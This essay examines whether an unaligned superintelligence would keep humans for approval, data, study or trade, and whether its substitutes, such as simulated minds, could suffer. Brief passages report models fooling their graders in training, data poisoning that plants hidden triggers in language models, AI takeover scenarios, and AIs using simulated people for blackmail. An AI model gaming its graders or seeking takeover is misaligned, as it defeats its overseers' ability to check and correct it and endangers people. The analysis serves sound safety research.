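AI developers have been looking for cheaper sources of approval for ordinary commercial reasons. A reward model is already a partial substitute for people, since it learns from a limited number of human choices and then scores millions of answers. In December 2022, Anthropic described a method called Constitutional AI, in which an AI used a short list of written principles to judge which answers were less harmful, while people still judged which were more helpful.

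Early comparisons found AI labelling cheaper than human labelling. Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT labelled the topics and opinions in tweets and news articles more accurately than crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the price. That task was simpler than rating a chatbot's answers, but Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google (2023) tested AI feedback in training by teaching one model to summarise texts using human preferences and another using an AI's preferences. Human judges preferred the first model's summaries to those of a model without such training 73% of the time, and the second model's 71% of the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

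By 2025, developers were training models on many tasks without asking people to judge the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model mainly on problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and coding problems. During training, its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more, while a program checked which were correct.

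AI graders have also taken over some judgements that no simple program can make. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025 partly by having it compare its own answers against written criteria. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses the document setting out its intended values to generate training data, including rankings of possible answers. Models have sometimes learned to fool their graders instead of doing the task. *AI 2027* notes that this happened in a training run at OpenAI.

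People still do much of the work, but more of it is now writing problems and marking schemes. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 grading criteria, and an AI did the grading. In September 2025, xAI dismissed about 500 of its general data labellers and said it would hire many more specialists. Companies also still collect ratings from ordinary users, which cost them almost nothing.

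Developers, then, mostly value human approval as a signal that improves the model, and they replace human raters when something else supplies that signal more cheaply. This replacement may also affect what future AIs want. An AI trained mostly on automatic tests seems more likely to end up wanting to pass tests than wanting people to like it. But many AI graders predict what a human would prefer, so an AI trained by them might still learn a goal that refers to humans.

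### How likely is a goal that needs real people?

Yudkowsky and Soares's symmetry example suggests that only a very peculiar goal would require humans. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they apply the same reasoning to truth, which Elon Musk's company xAI has said it wants its AI to value above all. They write that even if an AI was drawn to the kinds of truths that people tend to express, keeping people around would not be the best way to get more of them.

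But training does not pick goals at random. A chatbot's training is about people throughout, whereas symmetry has nothing in particular to do with them. The chatbot first learns to predict text that humans wrote, and then to produce answers that humans like. Kokotajlo and colleagues think such a model's concept of a sandwich is probably much like a person's, and its concept of a human may be as well. So an AI trained on human feedback is much more likely to want something from humans than an AI with a randomly chosen goal.

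Even an AI that wanted human approval would keep people like livestock only if its idea of approval excluded simulations and recorded praise but included the approval of people it had drugged or bred. Those requirements are hard to combine, because an AI that understood approval well enough to reject a recording might also understand that a drugged person's praise means very little, while an AI with a looser standard might accept either.

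People sometimes have goals of this mixed kind. Online advertisers pay for real humans to see their advertisements and spend money on detecting bots, but few check whether the viewers are happy or getting enough sleep. They insist on humans because bots don't buy anything. A superintelligence would not need customers, but the example shows that somebody can want real people without caring whether they are well.

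Attempts to make AI safer could conceivably produce such a goal. If developers noticed that their AI was satisfied by fake praise, they might train it until only praise from living humans would do. If they stopped there, they would have ruled out the three sources in the table that need the fewest resources without making sure that the people were free. Brian Tomasik argued more broadly in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence* (2018) that an AI whose goals are nearly right might cause more suffering than one whose goals are entirely alien. An AI with an alien goal would have no reason to keep anybody who could suffer.

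The outcome therefore seems unlikely, though more likely than the symmetry example implies. It depends on training that makes an AI want something from real people but fails to make it care what happens to them.

### Would delighted creatures be livestock?

Humans bred to approve might enjoy their lives. The AI would still meet most of the definition of treating them like livestock, since it would breed, confine and kill them according to how much approval they gave. It is harder to say whether the AI would disregard their welfare, because that depends on what it wanted from them.

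If the AI wanted humans to feel delighted, it would have a reason to keep them feeling good, but no reason to give them anything else that people want from life, such as friends or a choice of what to do. It might also kill each of them as soon as a younger one would feel more pleasure. If the AI wanted only the signs of delight, it would select for smiling, and the humans might be miserable even as they smiled.

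Breeding for friendly behaviour can work quickly. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing those least afraid of humans. Within about six generations, some pups wagged their tails and whined for attention. But a friendly animal may not be content. Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues (2017) linked the sociability of dogs to variations in genes that are missing in people with Williams syndrome. People with the syndrome are often unusually warm towards strangers, but many also suffer from severe anxiety.

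Philosophers disagree about whether breeding a being to like its situation removes the objection to putting it there. Paul Thompson (2008) discussed a strain of blind hens that seem less distressed by crowding than sighted hens. Farming them instead might reduce suffering, yet many people find the idea repugnant. Steve Petersen argued in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that it could be acceptable to create beings who want to do humans' chores, because they would be living as they wished. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2020) replied to such proposals that anyone who creates an AI with the moral status of a human should give it self-respect and the freedom to question its original values.

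Creatures bred to approve of everything could not question anything, and would probably approve even if something began to hurt them. That is a serious objection to breeding them, even for somebody who cares only about suffering. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the If Anyone Builds It website that egg producers face pressure to treat hens better only because some people care about hens as well as eggs. These creatures would have no such outsiders to speak for them.

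## Humans kept for data, study or trade

An AI that seeks approval may seek new approval every day, but an AI that has learned something from a person can store that knowledge and copy it using almost no resources.

Eggs are a continuing yield. Eating an egg destroys it, so hens have to lay more for tomorrow. A song is a one-time yield, since a billion people can listen to the recording after the singer has performed it once. The number of beings that a user has to keep is roughly

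**N = D / y**

where D is the number of new items the user wants in a year and y is the number that each being supplies. Farmers keep about 8 billion laying hens because people use about 1.7 trillion eggs a year and the average hen lays a little over 200. If people could copy eggs as they copy recordings, D would count only eggs that differed in some way that mattered from every egg already on file, and a few hens could supply the world.

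In *AI 2027*, the AIs kill nearly everyone but keep scans of their brains. Once an AI had scanned people's brains, their data would give it a reason to keep them alive only if the scans went out of date or somebody insisted on having the original people rather than copies.

### What AI developers still need from people

People wrote nearly all the text that early language models learned from, and developers also train models on work they commission from experts, such as solutions to problems and corrected code. Today's models could not exist without this material, but people have already produced most of it.

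In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, each about three-quarters of an English word. The estimate adjusts for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens.

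A developer that has used all the existing text can train the next model on it again, but lacks new text. People produce new language very quickly. Matthias Mehl and colleagues (2007) recorded students in the United States and Mexico, who spoke about 16,000 words a day. If everyone spoke that much, people would say as many words in about two days as there are in all public text. But another remark about the weather adds almost nothing to a model already trained on trillions of words, so D is far smaller than the number of words people say.

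Some copies of human data do go out of date. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, partly because people keep writing new ones about new products and slang. People are therefore a continuing source of data, but Google is mostly buying current information about humans for human customers.

For a while it looked as if models might have a more basic need for fresh human text, because they could get worse when trained on text written by other models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write replacements for them. They trained the next model on the replacements and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different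 colours.

When each model is trained on text generated by the one before, rare material disappears first. Suppose an expression appears in one sentence in 2,000, and a model generates 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the expression is about 61%, in which case the successor never learns it. Small errors also build up, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes.

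Later work made this look much less serious, and even in the original experiments, keeping a tenth of the human text prevented most of the damage. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that developers can avoid collapse by adding machine-written text to the old data instead of replacing it. In their simplest mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but stays below about 1.64 times its starting value if the data is added to, however many generations follow. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues were more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), finding that even one machine-made example in a thousand could eventually stop larger datasets from helping. But developers also filter what their models write. Microsoft trained its 2024 model Phi-4 on a mixture that was about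 40% machine-written, and on some science and mathematics tests it beat the larger model that had produced much of that text.

The remedy for collapse is therefore to keep the old human text, and an archive can do that without any living humans.

Expert work is more like a continuing yield, because developers keep wanting harder problems. Grand View Research, a market research company, valued the market for collecting and labelling data at $3.8 billion in 2024 and forecast growth of 28% a year, which implies about $5 billion in 2025 and $6 billion in 2026. Estimates vary widely, and $6 billion may be too low. The largest suppliers include Surge AI, which reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, and Mercor, which was valued at $10 billion in October 2025. Mercor said then that it was paying over 30,000 contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour,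 which works out to roughly 35 minutes of work per contractor per day.

If the whole $6 billion were spent on wages, it would pay for about 35,000 full-time workers at $85 an hour, or 600,000 at $5 an hour. Both numbers are tiny compared with 8 billion hens.

Even this demand would probably not outlast AI that learned directly from the world. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. It then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Most of life lacks Go's simple rules and clear winner, but an AI with laboratories and robots could test a new alloy by bending it. Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that future training would consist of checking designs against the laws of physics.

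An AI would still have to learn from people what they know and want, because it can't learn that from experiments on alloys. Developers pay for this information now because their customers are human. A superintelligence with no human customers would need to predict humans only while they could still help or obstruct it. Practical skills that nobody has written down, such as a violin maker's feel for wood, might interest it for longer, but recording them once could be enough.

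Captives would also be a risky source of training data, because they could sabotage it. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. A superintelligence would check its training data better than today's developers do, but it would have to weigh the effort of checking against whatever it still had to learn. Demand for data would thus keep perhaps hundreds of thousands of people in work, most of them part-time and on reasonable terms, until machines could learn without them, but it would give an AI no reason to breed more.

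### Musk's case for a curious AI

Musk argues more hopefully that the AI would keep people because it would find them interesting. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) reports that in July 2023, soon after founding xAI, Musk said a maximally curious AI would favour humanity because humanity is "much more interesting than not". He added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He thought making the AI curious was safer than trying to program morality into it, since somebody would have to choose whose morality to use.

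Musk defended the idea at more length to Patel. He argued that an AI that wants to understand the universe will also want to know where humanity is going. Killing everyone would get it only a few more robots or solar cells, and it would lose the chance to see how humans develop. Musk doesn't expect humans to stay in charge, and he called all of this a matter of probabilities. When Patel objected that people trying to understand the universe have not helped chimpanzees to spread, Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but chose to protect them.

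Musk compared humans to chimpanzees again in an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August 2026 and broadcast on 20 October. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, he said that a vastly superior AI might take little interest in ruling humans, much as people seldom interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, and that a curious one might prefer to see humanity continue and settle other planets. An editor's summary on the Chinese site Huxiu describes humanity as a valuable evolving sample for such an AI. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports that Musk added on 1 December that resilient humans could serve as a safeguard if digital intelligence proved fragile. This is much the same as Stock's idea of humans as insurance, and has the same drawbacks.

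Chimpanzees are a mixed precedent. Perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 remain in the wild, where they are endangered, though many reserves protect them. Scientists have also found them interesting enough to breed in captivity. In 1986 the US National Institutes of Health began breeding chimpanzees for AIDS research, but infected chimpanzees rarely became ill, and the agency stopped the breeding in 1995, when it had far more chimpanzees than it needed. It ended its support for invasive research on them in 2015, after an expert panel had found most of that research unnecessary and many people had objected to it. Surplus chimpanzees were retired to sanctuaries, which would not have happened if people had only been curious about them.

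Alexander makes the same objection by pointing out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies rarely fare well as a result. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or find both interesting and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks and prod them. Even if it began by studying happy humans, it would eventually learn a great deal about them and move on to studying something else.

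Musk's comparison with Mars also sets the bar too low. Premise 3 requires humans to compete with the best alternative use of the same resources, which nobody thinks is a desert. Patel asked why the AI would not prefer whatever it could turn humans into. Musk replied that identical robots would add little, but Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million different kinds. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, adds that leaving humans alone is very unlikely to be the best way to make the universe interesting, and that if an AI redesigned humanity to be as interesting as possible, people would probably not enjoy it. He also notes that an AI could most easily know where humanity will go by stopping it from going anywhere.

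In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a truth-loving superintelligence would be lethal because keeping people is a poor way to get truths. This is a strong reply to the claim that such an AI would value humans as fellow researchers. It is weaker against Musk's claim that humans are themselves worth knowing about, because an AI that wanted to learn about humans could not study something else instead.

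Musk also has a point about irreversibility. An AI that destroyed humanity might later think of a question that only humans could answer, and keeping some people alive as a precaution would take few resources. But storing DNA, brain scans and the contents of the internet would take even fewer and would preserve most of the ability to answer such questions, leaving out only what people would have gone on to do.

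### How many people would a study need?

Statistics lets a researcher learn a great deal from a few people. If somebody samples n people at random to find out what share of them have some trait, the margin of error is at most about

**1 / √n**

A sample of a thousand people gives an answer to within about 3 percentage points, and a sample of a million gives one to within a tenth of a point. This margin does not depend on how many people exist, provided that the sample is a small part of the population. Rare traits need larger samples. A researcher needs about 3 million people to have a 95% chance of including at least one with a one-in-a-million condition. UK Biobank, one of the largest medical studies in the world, has followed about half a million.

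An AI that wanted to study whole societies might need far more people, because each society would count as a single subject. An experiment on 1,000 societies of a million people each would involve a billion people. This kind of study would come closest to the scale of farming, and the AI would have to run it for generations to see how customs changed.

Keeping humans to study them would also be very slow for an AI that thinks many times faster than people do, which is one reason to expect it to use simulations instead. Alexander suggests that the AI might dissect a few thousand humans to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. These need not be detailed. In the computer game SimCity, a citizen is little more than a set of preferences about traffic, and that is enough to study traffic. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans, vaporise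 the originals, run a great many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones, and finally turn the Earth into a particle accelerator.

At first, the AI would have to check its simulations against real people, just as scientists check new laboratory methods against living animals. It could do this with a much smaller group, which it would need less as its predictions improved. A simulation could never predict exactly what a particular person would do in thirty years, but few scientific questions require such a prediction.

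Whether the AI would ever lose interest depends on what its curiosity consists of. Schmidhuber, who expected a simplicity-loving AI to love humans, also proposed a formal theory of curiosity in which the reward comes from getting better at prediction. Let L(t) be the number of bits the AI needs to describe everything it has recorded about humans after t rounds of learning. Its reward for round t is L(t − 1) − L(t), the number of bits it has saved. Over T rounds the rewards add up to

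**L(0) − L(T)**

which can't exceed L(0). Any fixed set of records therefore contains a limited amount of interest. New people add new records, but an AI that already understood humans well would find most of each record familiar and the rest close to random. Neither part would help it to predict better.

Other designs reward an AI for being surprised, and surprise need not run out. Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards, Deepak Pathak and colleagues (2018) tested such a system in a simulated maze, then added a television whose channels it could change at random. With the television on the wall, the system learned to find its way through the maze much more slowly, because the television kept surprising it. Alexander worried similarly about definitions based on complexity, since random noise is more complex than humans in some technical senses. An AI of this type might stay curious forever without having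 any use for people.

He also doubts that anyone could train an AI to be curious in exactly the intended way. If trainers reward behaviour that looks curious, the AI might explore lost cities and distant moons and end up wanting to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easier if the solar system were empty. Or it might care about existing things but not future ones, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate things.

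An AI that kept humans to study them would most likely need between a few thousand and a few million people, for decades or perhaps centuries. Farms hold more than 30 billion birds and mammals at any time, so even 3 million people would be about a ten-thousandth of that. If the AI wanted to watch natural behaviour, it could keep people in something like a nature reserve. Their conditions could also be worse than those on a farm, because the AI may want to study pain, whereas a farmer gains nothing from an animal's pain.

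### Humans as goods for trade

An AI with no use for humans might still keep them to sell. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argued that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine it didn't have to pay. That argument doesn't cover selling humans to a buyer who asked for them, because a better worker made from their atoms would be worthless to that buyer.

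If an AI kept humans for trade, the buyer would decide what counts as a substitute. China lends giant pandas to foreign zoos for up to $1 million a year per pair, and by 2024 there were about 750 in captivity worldwide. Zoo visitors insist on real pandas. When a Chinese zoo dyed some chow chows black and white in 2024, few visitors were satisfied, though many were amused. Captive pandas live in fairly good conditions because zoos and their visitors care about the animals as well as wanting to look at them. Farms in China and South-East Asia also hold about 8,000 tigers, many for their skins and for bones used in traditional medicines. Buyers of these products also insist on real tigers, but most don't ask how the tigers lived.

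Possible buyers of humans include surviving human powers, other AIs and distant civilizations. A government that still had nuclear weapons or its own AI might bargain for the lives of people elsewhere. Another AI might care slightly about humans, or expect to meet someone who does. Aliens might trade for humans out of kindness or because they collect civilizations. Some writers add acausal trade, in which two parties that can never communicate each do what the other would want because they expect the other to reason the same way. The partners in such a trade could in principle include humans in other branches of quantum reality who had built a friendly AI.

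The payment would not have to be large, though all this sounds far-fetched. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares that killing humans might gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more on preserving nature and honouring gods they don't believe in. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought an AI's small preferences for or against humans would matter more than the resources it could take from them.

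Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI by less than a month, mainly because it would have to expand its industry a little more carefully. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that the part of the universe anybody could ever reach shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion. An AI racing a rival would lose much more by waiting.

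A superintelligence would not necessarily leave Earth its sunlight just because the loss would be small. Yudkowsky has pointed out that this sunlight is about the same share of the sun's output as $77 was of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and that Arnault would not give a stranger $77 merely because he could afford to. He might well accept $80 for it, though, so a buyer could give the AI a reason to keep humans. Soares answers that the buyer would have to offer something the AI wants, and that humans would be competing with everything else the buyer could get for the same price.

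Greenblatt guesses there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because of its own preferences or because outsiders would pay it to. After allowing for AIs that are impatient, competing or careless, and for deaths during the takeover, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die. One reader of his notes put the chance that the AI would care even slightly at only 10 to 15%. The reader argued that aliens would pay for humans only if they were sad about losing humans in particular. If a trillion other happy beings would make them just as content, the AI could sell them something cheaper.

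How people would live also depends on what the buyer requires. Preserving the Earth would use more of the AI's resources than keeping people in shelters, which would use more than storing them as scans. Greenblatt estimates that scans would take perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources, and he counts scanning people against their will as killing them. Soares accepts that an AI might save human brain states and sell them to aliens, but he says people who ask why the AI would kill them are not usually hoping for that.

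The likely wait for alien customers is another reason for an AI to keep scans and DNA rather than living humans. Robin Hanson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that expanding civilizations would typically wait something like a billion years to meet each other. Keeping a living population for that long would take about 40 million human generations, and the last would not be much like the first unless the AI controlled their breeding. Storing scans and DNA would be far simpler, and the AI could make living people from them if a buyer wanted any.

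A more plausible reason to keep people alive is to trade with nearby partners who want them alive. A human government might refuse to surrender, or an allied AI might refuse to cooperate, unless the AI spared the people it controlled. This could protect billions of people, but only while the other side could still cause trouble. If the AI expected the other side to become helpless within a few years, the captives would be safe for about that long. Their conditions would depend on what the other side could observe and what it would offer in return for better treatment.

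Paying for humans can also encourage sellers to capture or breed more of them. In the 1990s, Western charities paid to free tens of thousands of slaves in Sudan, and critics argued that the money encouraged raiders to capture more people. A buyer who paid an AI for every living human would give it a reason to breed as many as possible, in the cheapest conditions the buyer would accept. Trade could then produce human farms larger than any chicken industry. A sensible buyer would avoid this by paying a fixed price for a fixed population and insisting on inspections, but a buyer who cared only about how many humans were alive might not.

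Greenblatt mentions that an AI, or somebody paying it, could threaten to harm humans to extract concessions, and says this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He sees little reason for anyone to care about hurting a powerless group of humans, and thinks such motives unlikely. The threat would work only on a party that valued those humans and still had something to concede. It would not require many hostages, but it would depend on their suffering, so the AI would have no reason to replace them with something that could not suffer unless it could fool the other side.

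## Whether the substitutes would be non-sentient

A hostage's suffering is part of what makes the hostage useful, but most uses of humans do not depend on suffering. An indifferent AI that replaced a human worker would have no preference about whether the replacement could suffer. It would compare only what each contributed and the resources each used. A substitute can use far fewer resources than a human and still be sentient, which here means capable of experiences that feel good or bad to it.

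Many cheap substitutes have been sentient. African clawed frogs replaced rabbits in pregnancy tests partly because doctors could reuse the frogs. Since the 1970s, Americans have eaten much less beef per person and much more chicken, which is cheaper. A beef cow yields roughly 250 kilos of meat and a chicken about 2, so replacing one cow takes more than a hundred chickens, which usually live in worse conditions. If a superintelligence replaced human workers with programs that could suffer, it might cause more suffering than if it had kept the humans.

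### Lazy rather than cruel

People who expect better technology to reduce suffering often rely on an argument that Ben West published in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* (2017). West had thought the future would probably be bad, partly because technology had made farming crueller. Chickens once had to go outside to get vitamin D, for example, but once farmers could add the vitamin to feed, they could keep the birds indoors for life. An acquaintance changed his mind over lunch in 2014 with roughly this argument:

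1. People are generally lazy, not evil.
2. They will therefore cause suffering only where it saves them effort.
3. The most efficient methods do not seem to involve suffering.
4. As technology improves, people will therefore move to methods that involve less of it.
5. Most people will also make a small effort to avoid causing suffering, and technology will reduce the effort required.
6. The future will therefore contain less suffering and will be good.

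West expects that producing meat without an animal will one day take less effort than raising a pig. He also sees no obvious reason a machine would have to feel anything to plough a field or harvest cocoa.

Steps 3 and 5 are separate reasons for optimism, and only step 3 applies to an unaligned superintelligence. Suppose two methods give the same result, but one of them causes suffering. Let C(painful) and C(painless) be their costs, and let w be the most that somebody would pay to avoid causing the suffering. That person uses the painful method if

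**C(painless) − C(painful) > w**

Shoppers who pay extra for free-range eggs have a w above zero, so technology helps if it narrows the gap between the costs of the painful and painless methods. An indifferent AI has a w of zero and would use the painful method even to save a billionth of a cent, so technology helps only if it makes the painless method cheaper than the painful one.

Step 1, however, applies better to the AI than to people. One reader objected that people have often tortured each other for religious reasons, which laziness does not easily explain. An indifferent AI would have no such motives.

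The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to step 3 in the comments because he thought nobody could predict what the lazy solutions of the future would be. Somebody who wanted to play a character in a realistic fantasy world might find it easiest to fill it with conscious characters. Even if very few people did this, the suffering could be astronomical, because the universe could support so much computing. Lazy ways of motivating, punishing and experimenting on digital minds might also cause suffering, according to another comment. West agreed and conceded that step 3 becomes less reasonable the more uses suffering turns out to have.

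Step 6 also requires more than a drop in the proportion of minds that suffer. If that proportion fell by a factor of a thousand while the number of minds grew by a factor of a million, a thousand times as many minds would suffer. Digital minds could multiply quickly enough for this to happen, because copying a program takes only seconds or minutes.

### Would horses have kept their jobs if they felt nothing?

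Jim Buhler, in *Future technological progress does NOT correlate with methods that involve less suffering* (2023), argues that West's examples don't support step 3. Tractors replaced horses because horses' bodies are weak compared with engines, and farmers would have replaced them even if horses had felt nothing. Buhler therefore considers the past link between efficiency and less suffering a lucky coincidence, and sees no reason to expect it to continue with digital sentient beings, which wouldn't have such limited bodies. Slavery is also a poor example for West, because the cotton gin increased the demand for slaves.

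Vasco Grilo, another forum user, replied that suffering can itself limit output. Beyond a certain point, worsening farm conditions kills or cripples so many animals that the farmer loses money. Buhler answered, and Grilo agreed, that the limit comes from the animals' physical needs, so a farmer whose hens had the same needs but no feelings would have to stop worsening conditions at the same point.

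This exchange matters for digital minds because injury and distress usually occur together in animals but need not in a program. A hen with a broken leg lays fewer eggs. A program might be in constant distress without wearing out its chip, and its owner would then have no commercial reason to relieve the distress.

West defended step 3 with the example of quicksort, a common method of sorting a list. He was fairly confident that quicksort doesn't suffer and that any sorting program that did would be less efficient, presumably because suffering would take extra computation. He exaggerated in calling quicksort provably the most efficient method, but his point doesn't depend on that. He did not know whether the same holds for more complex programs, but doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident that it doesn't.

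Buhler was sympathetic to the idea that it does, but he thought this would show only that suffering is an inefficient way to motivate a program. An experimenter who wants to learn about suffering would still need something that suffers. West replied that a few such cases would not make the future bad overall, because that would require most computation to involve suffering. Buhler said he was not claiming that it would, only that there is no reason to expect efficient methods to involve less suffering by default.

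Buhler is right about the historical record, because every case in it compares an animal or person with a machine that differs in many other ways, and none compares two machines that differ only in whether they suffer. West is right that isolated examples don't establish a general tendency towards suffering. But a single useful kind of suffering could still matter enormously if an AI had reason to produce it on a large scale. Just two uses of hens, for eggs and for meat, account for most of the land animals on farms.

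By 2023 West had become more worried that suffering might be useful. He suggested that the most efficient paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, might be one that is very sad about the lack of paperclips. Buhler didn't find this example very convincing.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, gives a better reason for the same worry. Evolution uses pain to teach animals, so AI systems might also learn more efficiently if they received negative rewards as well as positive ones, and sufficiently complex learners might suffer from them. But a negative number is not necessarily a pain. Suppose a program receives a reward between −1 and 0 at every step of an endless task, and its trainers add 1 to all the rewards so that none is negative. If the program values each later step at a fraction γ of the step before, the total value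 of every possible plan rises by

**1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)**

All plans gain the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Defining such a task therefore does not require negative rewards, although the change could affect how quickly the program learns it.

If AI systems suffer, it will be because of how they process rewards, not because some rewards are negative numbers. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, so some kind of warning signal is clearly useful. Nobody knows whether an equally good signal could work without hurting. The philosopher David Pearce has long argued that minds could be guided by differences between degrees of happiness, which would keep the information pain provides and remove the pain. Engineers who cared about their machines' welfare might try this, but an AI indifferent to it would do so only by luck.

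### Simulated people and mind crime

The substitutes most likely to be sentient are those that imitate human minds in detail. An AI could study simulated people, or seek their approval, using far fewer resources than it would need for captive ones. Nick Bostrom calls it mind crime when an AI mistreats morally important minds inside its own computations. *Superintelligence 12*, Katja Grace's 2014 instalment of an online reading group on his book, summarises an example in which an AI simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) uses such simulations to illustrate s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, a book by Rourke uses "mind crime" more broadly, for any abuse of conscious AI or of human brains copied into computers.

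Grace lists two further motives for simulating people. An AI might threaten to hurt them to blackmail somebody who cared about them, or it might want to make a real opponent unsure whether he was simulated. One member of the reading group calculated that if 63 billion simulated people and 7 billion real ones all believe they are real, a person with no other evidence should think it 90% likely that he is simulated. He might then hesitate to resist an AI that could switch him off.

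An AI could also create people unintentionally. Yudkowsky argued in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) that an AI trying to understand the humans around it would look for accurate models of why they act as they do and why they talk about having experiences. The most accurate model of a person might be detailed enough to be a person, although not the same one. *Mindcrime*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, gives the example of an AI considering whether somebody called Fred is unhappy. The AI may consider thousands or millions of hypotheses about unhappy versions of him. Each version might suffer while the AI ran it, and deleting one when new evidence ruled it out would amount to murder.

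As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposed a test that classes a program as either definitely not a person or uncertain, so that an AI could run only programs in the first class. Such a test would be hard to design because it would have to allow useful models of humans while excluding every model that was a person. An unaligned AI would also have no reason to use it.

The number of simulated people could be far larger than the number of farm animals. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough to power about 2.4 × 10²³ chips like Nvidia's H100 at 1.6 kilowatts each, if the AI could find the materials to build them. If simulating a brain takes between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, an AI that used a billionth of this computing power to simulate humans could run between 240 billion and 240 trillion of them at once. Even the lower figure is several times the number of birds and mammals on farms.

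Bostrom and his colleague Carl Shulman hold, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), that running a mind twice as fast gives it twice as much experience in the same time. In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), they discussed minds that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If such minds are possible, an AI might also find, by accident, a design that produces misery just as efficiently.

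### Would a coarser model do?

An AI would save computing power by simulating people only in as much detail as its predictions required, much as SimCity reduces citizens to their preferences about traffic. It could assign a 30% chance to a person being unhappy and work out the consequences without simulating an unhappy person.

Fairly crude models can already predict some human behaviour. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and asked it to answer a long survey as each of them would. Its answers matched theirs 69% of the time, while the people matched their own answers 81% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices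 better than existing psychological models in nearly every experiment.

Neither project simulated a brain. But the survey answers and button presses they predicted are a small part of what people do, and are much easier to predict than a whole life. Both projects also used language models, so we can be certain that their simulated people are non-sentient only if we are certain that language models are.

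How much detail an AI's model of people needs depends on what the AI is predicting. It can predict an election from records of how people have voted before. No record covers how an unfamiliar drug would change somebody's mood, so to predict that, the AI might have to model what produces the mood. It could probably simplify the model as it came to understand those causes, but only until its predictions began to get worse. Nobody knows whether a model with the remaining detail would be sentient.

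For a few purposes, even a perfect prediction would not be enough. An AI that wanted somebody to feel delighted would need a mind that could feel delight, though perhaps not a human one, so a non-sentient machine could not be a substitute.

### Can present AI systems suffer?

Researchers have tested AI systems for signs of consciousness in several ways, but none of the results is close to decisive. In most of this work, researchers look for any experience at all. Sentience, as defined here, also requires the experience to feel good or bad, so a positive result would not show whether the system could suffer.

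Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues assess AI systems for consciousness by checking whether they have features that scientific theories associate with it. They look at how a system works and largely ignore the text it produces. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when a limited store broadcasts it to the rest of the mind. In 2023 they concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building a system with the features on their list. They defended the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025).

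Theories of consciousness contradict each other, so the Digital Consciousness Model (Rethink Priorities, January 2026) estimates how likely a system is to be conscious according to each of many views, then combines the estimates. The evidence counted against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and much more strongly against it in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Newer language models are more capable, but nobody has established how closely consciousness is related to capability.

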